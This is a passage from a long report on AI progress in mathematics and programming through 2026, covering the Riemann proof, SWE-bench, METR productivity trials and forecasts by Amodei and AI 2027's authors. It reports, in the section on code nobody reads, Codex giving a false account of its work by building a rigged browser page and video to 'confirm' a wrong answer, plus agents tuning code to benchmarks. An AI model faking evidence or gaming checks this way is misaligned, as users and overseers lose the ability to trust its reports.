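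The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several separately written programs then checked the proof, including two that had been formally proven never to accept a false proof.

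Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one checker got through the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Alpöge put the proof's length at more than 250,000 pages, according to Dupré (2026) in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. A person reading 50 pages a day would need almost 14 years to finish it.

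Tao had warned in August that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain, and one appeared three months later. He had argued that solving a problem used to bring other benefits, such as new techniques and better understanding, so mathematicians could use solutions as a rough measure of overall progress. AI can produce solutions without those benefits. He expected proofs to go from scarce to abundant, piling up faster than people could explain them or work them into textbooks. The lack of understanding affects how useful the Riemann proof is to mathematicians, but it isn't evidence against AI having helped to find it.

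Forecasters were also surprised. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the announcement they "still had Riemann at 2035". They had already seen the quasi-Riemann result and hundreds of others. If 2035 was their median, they could have given a fair probability to an earlier date, but their central estimate was about nine years too late.

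### Binder's count

A list of AI's famous successes can mislead because it leaves out the famous problems that AI did not solve. In December 2026, Damon Binder tried to correct for this by choosing the problems before checking which had been solved. With help from an AI model, he searched zbMATH Open, the main index of mathematical papers, and ranked open problems by how often titles and abstracts mentioned them. He then counted how many of the most-mentioned problems people or AI had resolved in each year since 1975.

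| Rank by mentions | Resolved 1975–2025 | Share resolved per year | Resolved since May 2026 | Share resolved, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 1.0% | 5 | 95% |
| 11–30 | 10 | 1.0% | 4 | 38% |
| 31–100 | 39 | 1.1% | 23 | 62% |
| 101–300 | 123 | 1.3% | 63 | 60% |

Thirty-two of the top 100 problems had been resolved in six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four, in 1984 and 2008. Binder counted almost a third of the top 300 as resolved. At the historical rate of about 1% a year, that would have taken more than 25 years.

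The count has weaknesses. Mentions measure how much mathematicians write about a problem, not how difficult it is, and problems with well-known names are easier to search for. Binder also included problems that people solved with heavy help from AI, and he acknowledged that several of the proofs might be wrong. But even if half of the 32 failed, the remaining 16 would be four times the previous full-year record.

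Binder also estimated that the computing for a successful solution cost $110 on average, based on nine problems with usable data. Formalising a proof in Lean cost about $940 on average, based on 49 problems. Navier–Stokes was an outlier, at $2.7 million for the solution alone. Binder calls these figures highly uncertain because the companies publish little about their computing. The figures also exclude the cost of training the models. Still, they suggest that most of the results did not require enormous spending on each problem.

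The count gives little support to the idea that AI was unusually good at finding counterexamples, which the summer's results had seemed to fit for a while. By December there were enough cases to compare AI's results with people's. Explicit counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the problems that people had resolved over the previous decade. Disproofs of every kind made up about a third of both groups. The comparison also bears on Gowers's relief in May that the unit distance result was a counterexample.

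## Programming: from contest puzzles to agents that write most of the code

Programmers had an older argument for doubting AI than mathematicians did. Fred Brooks, who had managed development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in the 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet* that the hard part of making software is deciding exactly what it should do and designing how its pieces fit together, rather than writing the code. He called this work essential and the rest accidental. The accidental work was expressing a design in a programming language and getting it to run. Better languages and machines had already removed much of it, so he predicted that no single invention would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade.

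The prediction follows from a short calculation. If accidental work takes up a fraction *a* of a programmer's time, a tool that removes all of it multiplies the programmer's output by 1/(1 − *a*). A tenfold gain needs *a* to be at least 0.9, and Brooks doubted that it was still that high. The decade his prediction covered ended in 1996, but programmers kept using the argument. In January 2026, a commenter on Slashdot's *Ruby on Rails Creator Says AI Coding Tools Still Can't Match Most* (2026) wrote that coding was by far the easiest part of software development.

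David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, expressed a similar doubt in his blog post *The premise trap*. Villpress' *Ruby on Rails Creator Says AI Coding Tools Are ‘Superb Junior Programmers’* dates the post to December 2024. Hansson wrote that AI was like "a superb junior programmer", fluent in the syntax of every language but building on assumptions that nobody had questioned. He said a senior programmer needed as long to check those assumptions as to do the work. Hansson thought the next big leap was unlikely until models could learn from a vast amount of companies' private code. He gave no date or probability, and he hoped the post would "age badly within a few short years". A month later Dave Thomas, co-author of *The Pragmatic Programmer*, published the essay *AI Coding Is Based on a Faulty Premise*.

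### Contest problems

Programming contests leave out part of what Brooks called essential, because the organisers specify exactly what each program must do, but contestants still have to design a method. In "Backspace", a medium-difficulty problem from the contest site Codeforces, the program receives two strings of letters and must decide whether someone typing the first could produce the second by pressing backspace in place of some letters. For example, "ababa" can become "ba" but not "bb". A good method compares the strings from the end. If the last letters match, the program moves on to the next pair. If they differ, it drops the last two letters of the first string, because each backspace replaces one letter and deletes the one before it.

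*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepMind's AlphaCode, a system that used language models trained on public code and then on past contest problems. For each new problem, AlphaCode generated many programs, discarded those that failed the examples in the problem statement, grouped the rest and submitted a small selection. Earlier models had solved between 1% and 5% of such problems. In ten simulated contests, each with more than 5,000 participants, AlphaCode ranked on average within the top 54.3%, just below the median.

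AlphaCode's estimated rating was still higher than that of 72% of people who had competed in the previous six months. Li and colleagues suggested that the two figures differ because stronger contestants compete more often. They also noted that people who enter contests are a self-selected minority of programmers, so neither figure compares it with programmers in general.

Three and a half years later, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the leading contest for university teams. The best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). But a month later, a well-known AI researcher still found coding agents of little use for his own project.

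### SWE-bench and its successors

Most professional programming consists of changing existing software. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built from 2,294 such changes to 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each task gives the model a real bug report or feature request and the project's code, which averages about 438,000 lines in 3,000 files. The model must change the code to fix the bug or add the feature. Its change is checked with tests that the original programmer added or edited when doing the same task. At least one of these tests fails before the change and must pass afterwards, and existing features must keep working.

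One task comes from Astropy, a Python library for astronomers. Its users can build models by combining simpler ones, and a function returns a grid of ones and zeros showing which outputs depend on which inputs. A user reported that when one combination was nested inside another, the grid showed two independent parts as depending on each other. The cause was a line that filled a block of the grid with 1s when it should have copied in the grid for the nested part. The human fix replaced `1` with `right`, the name of that nested grid, so nearly all the work is in finding the line.

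In 2023 a language model had to do this seeing only the files that a keyword search had picked out. In almost half the tasks, at one setting, the search found none of the files that needed changing. The model then wrote its change in one go, without running any code. Anthropic's Claude 2, the best model tested, resolved 1.96% of the tasks, or about 45, and fewer than half of its changes were in a form that could be inserted into the project. When Jimenez and colleagues gave it the files that the human had edited, it still resolved only 4.8%, so the poor search explains only a small part of the failure.

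The 2023 paper that introduced SWE-bench predicted that the benchmark's difficulty would make it useful for measuring progress over the long term. In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that programmers had checked for fairness. Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The following February, 28 months after the original paper, OpenAI said the subset had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), the models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The exposure would have raised scores and the flawed tests would have lowered them, so the last few percentage points of improvement meant little, but neither problem could plausibly account for most of the rise from 2% to 80%.

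SWE-bench also gives full credit to a change that passes the tests but is too clumsy for anyone to want to maintain. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition released on 27 October 2026, grades each change on whether the project's maintainer would accept it. In November Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison. AI had therefore not mastered this test, although by then many programmers had stopped writing code by hand.

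### Karpathy's three months

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and a former director of AI at Tesla, recorded his change of mind almost month by month. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that agents "just don't work" and that fixing their problems would take about a decade.

Karpathy had recently spent just over a month building nanochat, a compact program for training a chatbot. *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* reproduces what he told Patel about using agents on it. They kept treating his code as conventional. When he wrote his own routine for synchronising eight processors, they kept suggesting the standard component. They also added needless safeguards and called outdated functions. He could clean up the result, but overall it was "not net useful". He said the industry was pretending that this was amazing when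 it was "slop". He preferred to write code himself and let a model complete the line he had started.

Karpathy expressed two different doubts in the interview. His forecast of a decade was for an agent that could work like an employee or an intern, a definition that Willison (2025) immediately noticed was different from his own. A coding agent can be useful long before it reaches that standard, and Karpathy already used Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, every day. He found them good at routine code of a kind common on the internet. His other doubt, about unusual code, concerned the agents of the time, and he made no forecast about it.

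Andrej Karpathy says he did about 80% of his coding by hand in November and left 20% to agents, and that the proportions reversed in December (The Decoder, *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*). On 26 December he posted a message that begins "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer" (reprinted in Ramblings of Software Craftsman, *Karpathy*, 2026). He thought he could be ten times more powerful if he combined the past year's tools properly, and he called failing to do so a "skill issue".

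His later posts credited the models. About a month afterwards, he wrote that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December. In a post that Willison (2026) quoted on 26 February, he said that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He described requesting a video-analysis dashboard and getting a finished one 30 minutes later, work that he said would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* also covers the post.

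On this account, Karpathy's October verdict on coding agents was right when he gave it but out of date about two months later. His list of their faults had hardly changed by January, when he still complained that they made unchecked assumptions and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do, and he advised people to "watch them like a hawk" on code that mattered. But by then the agents saved him more work than they caused. It is too early to judge his forecast that an AI employee was a decade away, and he has not said in any of these posts that it was wrong.

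### Hansson, Ronacher and Willison

Hansson changed his mind in stages. On 7 January 2026, 13 months after his junior-programmer post, he wrote in *Promoting AI agents* (Hansson, 2026) that agents could make "production-grade contributions" to real software. But he was "nowhere close" to having them write 90% of his code, the share that Anthropic's chief executive had predicted for the industry in 2025. On 16 January, Slashdot reported on a podcast in which he sounded much more doubtful, though it may have been recorded before the January post. He compared AI to "a flickering light bulb", said it still couldn't match most junior programmers, and noted that humans had written 95% of Fizzy, a new product from his company, 37signals.

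In September he opened Rails World, a conference in Austin, by announcing that 37signals was "pencils down" on writing code by hand. "I have retired from being a professional programmer," he said, according to Norman's *What About Rails?* In about eight months, his estimate of how much agents could do for him had risen from well under 90% to nearly everything. He predicted that by the end of 2026 writing code by hand would make no economic sense for "virtually all programmers". He did not say how to test this prediction, and he may now be overconfident after two years of being too cautious.

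The conference audience had moved just as far. *Look at all the things he's not doing* (Croll, 2026) reports that when Hansson polled the audience, only five of about 1,200 people were still writing substantial amounts of code by hand. People who attend software conferences are keener on new tools than most, and few would want to stand out in a show of hands, but these two biases alone are unlikely to explain such a lopsided result.

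Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, had changed his habits earlier. In *A Year Of Vibes*, Ronacher (2025) quotes a post from June 2025 in which he was already using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, "almost entirely hands-off". He added that he would not have believed this six months before. So agents worked for some experienced programmers before December, at least on some kinds of project.

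Simon Willison, a co-creator of the Django web framework, had followed language models closely for years, but he did not rely on Claude Code for daily work because he had to correct it too often. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), he writes that this changed with Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, the first model he had used with Claude Code that gave correct results by default. Hansson named the same day as the turning point, according to a Russian forum post, *Создатель Ruby on Rails объявил о конце эпохи ручного написания кода* (2026).

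Karpathy, Willison and Hansson all place the change within the same few weeks, which is good evidence that it was real. Their accounts aren't fully independent, though, since they were trying the same new models and could read each other's posts. Willison also points out that the December holidays gave many people time to experiment, so some of the sudden shift may have come from programmers discovering what agents could already do.

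### Why agents became useful so suddenly

Hansson credited better tools more than better models. Agents could now use the command line, run tests on their own work and look up documentation, none of which the models tested on SWE-bench in 2023 could do. Tools alone can't explain the timing, though, because Claude Code was already nine months old when Opus 4.5 came out. The model also has to interpret the test results and keep track of its goal over dozens or hundreds of steps.

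Karpathy named coherence and persistence over long tasks as the main improvements. Small gains in reliability matter a great deal on such tasks because errors accumulate, as they do in long proofs. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting through each step without an error it can't repair, it finishes a 200-step task about 13% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes about 82% of the time.

Whether that is useful depends on how long the programmer spends supervising. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, or 20 minutes to describe to an agent and check, and the programmer has to do it by hand anyway if the agent fails. With a success rate p, using the agent takes 20 + 60(1 − p) minutes on average. That is 72 minutes at a 13% success rate, which is longer than doing the task by hand, and 31 minutes at 82%. The agent's steady improvement has therefore changed the programmer's best choice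 from working by hand to using the agent. Willison (2026), in *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, similarly describes the November models as incremental improvements that crossed "an invisible line".

The same calculation explains why Hansson was so pessimistic in 2024. He thought checking an agent's work took as long as doing it, so the 20 minutes would be 60 and delegation could never save time, however good the agent was. A programmer in that position has to find a faster way of checking than reading every line.

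### Code that nobody reads

Several programmers have stopped reading the code that AI writes for them. McCreary (2026), in *I don't write code anymore*, describes making this change over about a year. In late 2025 he used AI only for tedious snippets and reviewed every line. By early 2026 he was writing the tests and having AI write code to pass them, by spring AI was writing both the tests and the code, and by summer he no longer reviewed the code. McCreary quotes Robert Martin, whose book *Clean Code* taught many programmers to care about readable code, as saying that he reads none of what his agents write. Martin instead checks their work with tests and quality measurements.

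Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, went further and said in an interview that "coding is solved". In *What Boris Cherny's "coding is solved" statement means for learners*, Studdert (2026) reports that Cherny had not written any code by hand in 2026. Cherny works for the company that sells the tool, and his job is an unusually favourable case for AI coding.

Norman made a similar objection to Hansson's keynote, arguing that 37signals sells simple products and that its success depends more on design and marketing than on solving hard technical problems. He agreed that a programmer can leave the code unread if somebody checks the results and corrects the agent, "at least for small apps and easy problems". Croll also accepted that software development had changed permanently, and had shipped and reviewed 21 bug fixes in one day. But he complained that Hansson had gone straight from "the model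 got good at writing code" to no longer needing to care about the code, without explaining the step in between. Tagwerker, who was in the audience, also disagreed with treating code as a black box (*DHH, AI, and the Future of Rails*, 2026).

Dan Luu's *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island* gives a more concrete reason for distrust. Around the middle of 2025, Luu asked Codex to find which change to a program had introduced a bug. Codex first named a change from outside the possible dates, then one or two other wrong ones, and finally a plausible one. When Luu asked for proof, Codex reported that it had written a test confirming the answer. Luu then asked for a video, and Codex produced a convincing one in which the feature worked before the change and failed after it. Luu tried to reproduce this by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser page designed to fail.

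This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on tests that the agent writes itself. McCreary's answer is to have other agents attack the code and look for gaps in the tests, which helps only if those agents are honest and don't miss the same problems as the first one. The episode predates the models that changed Karpathy's mind, but recent agents have faults too. Norman, in *Hardly Promethean*, cites Luu's August 2026 warning that agents tune programs for benchmarks rather than real use and design experiments poorly without human help.

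Luu nevertheless uses agents heavily and is comfortable shipping code that no human has reviewed. He used to work at Centaur, a chip company that did not review code by default. About 1,000 machines ran tests day and night for some 20 designers and 20 test engineers, and most of the machines ran new, randomly generated tests. The company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Luu therefore thinks people overrate human review, which lets through far more bugs than that at a typical software company. Centaur's record supports dropping review only where tests are equally thorough, and Luu says few software companies have such tests.

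Tests can show that a program works, but not that it will be easy to change later. Hansson responds that only the agents need to understand the code. He is having them rewrite the server for HEY, his company's email service, in Rust, a language he dislikes and is happy never to look at. He says the new version needs 99% less processing power.

intertwingly's *Pencils Down, Notation Up* (2026) tests how far this can go with a thought experiment. The blog's author used a compiler to convert Campfire, a chat program from 37signals, from Rails into C, a language much closer to the machine's own instructions. Both versions do the same job, but an agent that has to change one of them faces very different amounts of code.

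| | Campfire in Rails | Campfire in C |
|---|---|---|
| Total size | about 60,000 tokens | about 4 million tokens |
| Fits in the text an agent can read at once | yes | no |
| Lines that mention "boosts", one of its features | 20 | 1,220 |

The totals aren't quite comparable because the C version includes the Rails framework, but all 1,220 lines about boosts come from Campfire. The example is extreme, since nobody would write C like this by hand. But it shows that compact, well-organised code saves work for agents as well as for people, so an agent that writes 1,000 lines where 100 would do makes its own next task harder.

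### How much of Brooks's argument survives

Figures from one software company fit Brooks's calculation surprisingly well. *Writing code by hand is over, forever* (Capella Sánchez, 2026) reports that the team at Filestage went from about 200 to 300 accepted changes a month, with no increase in bug reports. Suppose AI removed all the work of writing code and changed nothing else. A gain of 1.5 times would then mean that writing code had taken up a third of the team's time (1 − 1/1.5). The changes have also become bigger, so the real gain is probably larger, and any change in the number of staff would affect it too. The gain is far from tenfold, but it is still better than the result of a 2025 trial, in which experienced developers were slower with AI.

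Hansson's own figures appear to show a much larger gain. According to Norman, Hansson said he produced 150,000 lines of code in August 2026, compared with an average of about 30,000 a year before language models, or about 60 times as many lines per month. He admitted that lines are a poor measure and that much of the new code was wordy Rust, so the increase is weak evidence of how much his output of useful software grew.

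A better candidate for a tenfold gain comes from Anthropic. In a video for investors, which Willison transcribed, the company said that getting its software to run on a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers months. It said that in 2026 its Mythos model got Claude running on AMD chips in three days with almost no human help. Anthropic was promoting its own product, but even if the real saving was a tenth of what the video implies, it would easily pass Brooks's threshold.

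In both HEY and the AMD project, the software already existed, which helps reconcile them with Brooks. Nobody had to decide what the software should do, and the agents could compare the new version with the old one. Most of the essential work was already done, so nearly all the remaining work was accidental, and the calculation allows a very large gain. Filestage's programmers were extending a product, which requires new decisions about what it should do, and their gain was much smaller. One team's count is too little to prove the pattern, but it is what we would expect from Brooks's distinction.

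However, Brooks's limit holds only if the tool leaves the essential work to people, and AI no longer does. By November 2026 Willison felt that Claude Fable 5.2 could build any software he could imagine and describe clearly. That would still leave the hard part to people, since a clear description is most of what Brooks meant by a specification, but Willison had also watched a model work from a very unclear description.

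In August Willison asked two models to make video games, and both games were dull. In a talk on 25 September, he reassured an audience of developers that designing a fun game still seemed to need a human. Within four weeks he had told Claude Opus 5.5, which had gone on sale three days before the talk, that his latest game wasn't fun enough and that it should make it "a LOT more fun". The model spent 12 hours testing new features and rebalancing the play, and Willison found the result deeply entertaining. He is the only judge of that, and it was his own game, but deciding what would make a game fun is design in Brooks's sense.

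## Predictions that ran ahead of events

Some people made the opposite error and expected AI to succeed at mathematics or programming much sooner than it did. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". An archived mailing-list post, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, quotes the prediction and gives their reasons, which were recent results and the pace of research.

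One of those results was their own Logic Theorist, a program they had conceived in December 1955. It proved theorems in propositional logic, the study of how statements combine through words such as "and", "or" and "not". According to *The Logic Theorist and its children*, they listed the program as a co-author of an article about it, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* was apparently unwilling to publish the article. But logicians had already proved the theorems, and people had chosen them for the program. The Logic Theorist showed that a computer could find proofs in a small formal system, but it gave little idea of how much harder it would be to prove an important new theorem.

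The deadline passed in 1968. A generous judge might say the prediction came true in 1996, when a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, 68 years after the prediction, meets almost any standard. Simon and Newell were right that a computer could do it, but it took between four and seven times as long as they predicted. Hut and Coulom overestimated how long Go would take by a similar factor.

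For decades, though, nobody could tell whether the prediction was early or false. Simon later predicted that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a person could do, and the failed forecasts became an embarrassment to the field. Anyone who knew only this record had good reason to be cautious. Laplace's rule of succession quantifies that caution using only how long an event has failed to happen. After *n* years without it, the chance of going another *m* years without it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). In 2021, 63 years after the prediction and leaving EQP aside, the chance of five more years without an important theorem was 64/69, or about 93%, which left about a 7% chance of success by 2026.

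Christiano's estimate for the olympiad was similar, at 8%. But the rule gives the same answer whether a field has made no progress or has just started using language models. That answer is a sensible starting estimate for someone who can't judge the methods, and evidence about the methods should then change it.

### METR's trial of AI coding tools

In 2025 experts were too optimistic about AI tools that were already on sale. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested the tools in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a randomised trial for METR, which measures what AI systems can do. They paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work between February and June on open-source projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had contributed to their projects for an average of five years.

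Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. If so, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers usually recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes a reviewer requested.

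Fixing the tasks in advance avoided a problem with earlier studies, which had counted lines of code or accepted changes. AI can raise both counts without increasing the amount of useful work done, because it may write longer code or lead people to split one task into several.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. Becker and colleagues had also asked economists and machine-learning experts to predict the result, and offered them up to $50 or $100 for accuracy.

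| Who estimated | Change in time with AI | Time for a task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economists | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| The developers, before the tasks | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| The developers, after the study | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The size of the slowdown is uncertain. Tasks randomly assigned to allow AI took 34% longer on average, but they happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own estimates. Correcting for this reduced the slowdown to 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The interval only just excludes zero, but the large savings that the experts predicted are far outside it.

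### Why the developers misjudged their speed

The developers were free to ignore the AI, so they would presumably have stopped using it if they had noticed that it was slowing them down. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI, so they could tell which tasks would be long, but they misjudged the effect of AI on those times. That effect is hard to learn from experience, because a developer does each task only once, with AI or without it, and never finds out how long it would have taken the other way.

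Developers may also have mistaken easier work for faster work. Screen recordings showed that when they used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the results and doing nothing visible. Some said the work took less effort, although Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that developers were trading speed for ease.

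AI slowed the developers down more on familiar kinds of task. One developer wrote that an agent could never beat the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of the code, but another, using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points when saving code) for the first time, thought AI had saved three hours. The models also missed unwritten rules of the projects, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of the models' suggestions.

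Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or later models. They had already seen agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the core of some of these tasks correctly but leave out tests and documentation. The experts were wrong about whether the tools of early 2025 saved time in this setting, but they might still have been right about later tools.

### A second trial that developers did not want to join

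METR began another trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had reduced the time returning developers took by 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

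METR called these data unreliable and thought the true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI, and METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. People who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long any one task had taken.

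A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks it helps with most. If a developer withholds tasks that would take up a third of their time without AI, and AI halves the time for those but saves only 4% on the rest, the true saving is ⅓ × 50% + ⅔ × 4% ≈ 19%, while the trial would measure 4%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this. The saving was 6% across the whole sample and 12%, still modest, on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

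Developers' own estimates are much higher, but hard to trust. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent believed AI had tripled their speed. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the period when the first trial measured a slowdown. The survey and the trial involved different people, and value is not the same as speed, but METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

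Even a real saving in coding time may not produce much more software. Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms for *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* and found that agents made coding more productive, but output did not rise as much. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. By 2026 the experts were probably right that AI saved time, but no trial had confirmed a saving near 39%.

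### Amodei's 90% prediction

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known forecast about programming on 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). "I think we'll be there in three to six months," he said of a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and in twelve months "we may be" in one where AI writes essentially all of it. He expected programmers to still decide what an application should do, how to design it and whether it was secure.

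The deadline for the 90% prediction was therefore 10 September 2025. Amodei did not say whether he meant the code at Anthropic or everyone's code, or how to count it. The usual measure is lines merged, which are lines that a team accepts into its shared code. A wider count includes scripts that somebody runs once and throws away. If a programmer writes 100 lines a day by hand and an agent adds 900 lines of throwaway scripts, AI writes 90% of the code on the wider count but none of the merged code, and the programmer may be barely more productive.

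Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, checked the prediction about seven months after Amodei made it. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* uses the interpretation most favourable to him, which counts only code at Anthropic. Redwood Research estimated, partly from private conversations with employees, that AI wrote about half of the merged lines of code. On some teams the share was about 90%, and including one-off scripts might have brought the company-wide figure close to that.

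Amodei presented the outcome more favourably. In September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. In October he called the prediction "absolutely true" within the company, then added that he meant it was true of many teams, but "not uniformly". Redwood Research was more concerned about his reluctance to admit the error than about the error itself.

The prediction was much further off for the industry as a whole. DX, a company that measures the work of software teams, put AI's share of merged code at 22% in the last quarter of 2025, using data from 425 organisations. Some individuals had already reached Amodei's figure. In September Willison quoted Armin Ronacher as saying that AI had written more than 90% of one component at his new company. That autumn, reporters at The Information asked Claude, which Amodei's company makes, to grade the prediction, and it gave an F.

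### The share of AI-written code in 2026

By the following spring, AI was writing close to 90% of Anthropic's code. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Some of the remainder was automatically generated, so people had written less than 20% by hand. Before February 2025, Claude's share had been in the low single digits. Amodei foresaw the change just as it was beginning, but he expected it to take six months and it took more than a year.

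The same change was slower elsewhere. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI's share of new code at Google rose from 50% in autumn 2025 to 75% in April. According to DX's *AI in engineering*, AI's share of merged code passed half in the second quarter. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, found that agents wrote about 47% of their code and that only about 22% of developers put the share above 80%.

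The JetBrains figure is probably a little high. Respondents chose ranges, and JetBrains used the midpoints, so the averages for agent-written, AI-assisted and hand-written code add up to 112%. Scaling them down to 100% gives about 42% for agents. In *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages*, Nesbitt (2026) avoided self-reports by counting changes with an explicit AI label in important open-source packages. The count is a minimum because many people don't label their use of AI.

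| Period | Code counted | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | merged lines at Anthropic, outside estimate | about 50% |
| Late 2025 | merged code at 425 organisations | 22% |
| April 2026 | new code at Google | 75% |
| May 2026 | merged code at Anthropic | over 80% |
| April–June 2026 | merged code at over 400 companies, developers' estimates | over 50% |
| May–July 2026 | work code of over 15,000 developers, their own estimates | about 47% |
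| July 2026 | changes to critical open-source packages with an AI label | 5.3%, up from 0.5% in August 2025 |

EconoTimes points out that these figures can't be averaged, because they cover different people and use different definitions. But every broad measure is well below 90%, so the prediction was still false for the industry about ten months after its deadline. The share was rising fast on all of these measures, so the mistake looks like one of timing. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) contains a similar judgement. Its writer had saved the prediction for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but decided that Amodei had mostly been too glib.

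Amodei later told Patel that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". An error of that size matters little in a forecast for 2040, but an event predicted to happen within six months could take up to five times that long.

### How AI 2027's authors graded their scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. In the scenario, AI automates all coding during 2027 and by the end of that year is superintelligent, meaning that it far surpasses people at intellectual work. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who had helped write the scenario, checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They concluded in February that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July raised this estimate to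 about 75%.

They gave each quantity a pace multiplier, which is 1 if progress matches the scenario and 0.5 if it is half as fast. In the scenario, the leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, so on a simple count of months the multiplier is 2 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.33. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain.

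The overall figure depends on how one combines the multipliers. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged them by category and got between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75% (their median is 84%), but that method gives the most weight to the category with the most predictions.

It was also partly unclear what the scenario had predicted. One of its forecasts concerned the length of coding task, measured by the time a person needs, that AI can complete 80% of the time. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the scenario's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the published graph, which contained an error. The published graph is the better standard for a test fixed in advance, because it is what readers saw.

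The scenario's final year, 2027, runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, these figures become 32 and 51 months, so that year's events would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, they would fall between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so in February they moved the range later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automation of all coding was 2029 and Lifland's was the early 2030s, both later than in the scenario.

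Calculating dates this way treats every shortfall as a delay, so a low multiplier postpones the events in the scenario but never rules them out unless progress stops altogether. This is reasonable for revenue or benchmark scores, which were already rising, but less reasonable for the step from automated coding to superintelligence. The figures for 2025 show only how fast AI was approaching that step, not whether it will happen.

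## How surveys, forecasting tournaments and company leaders scored

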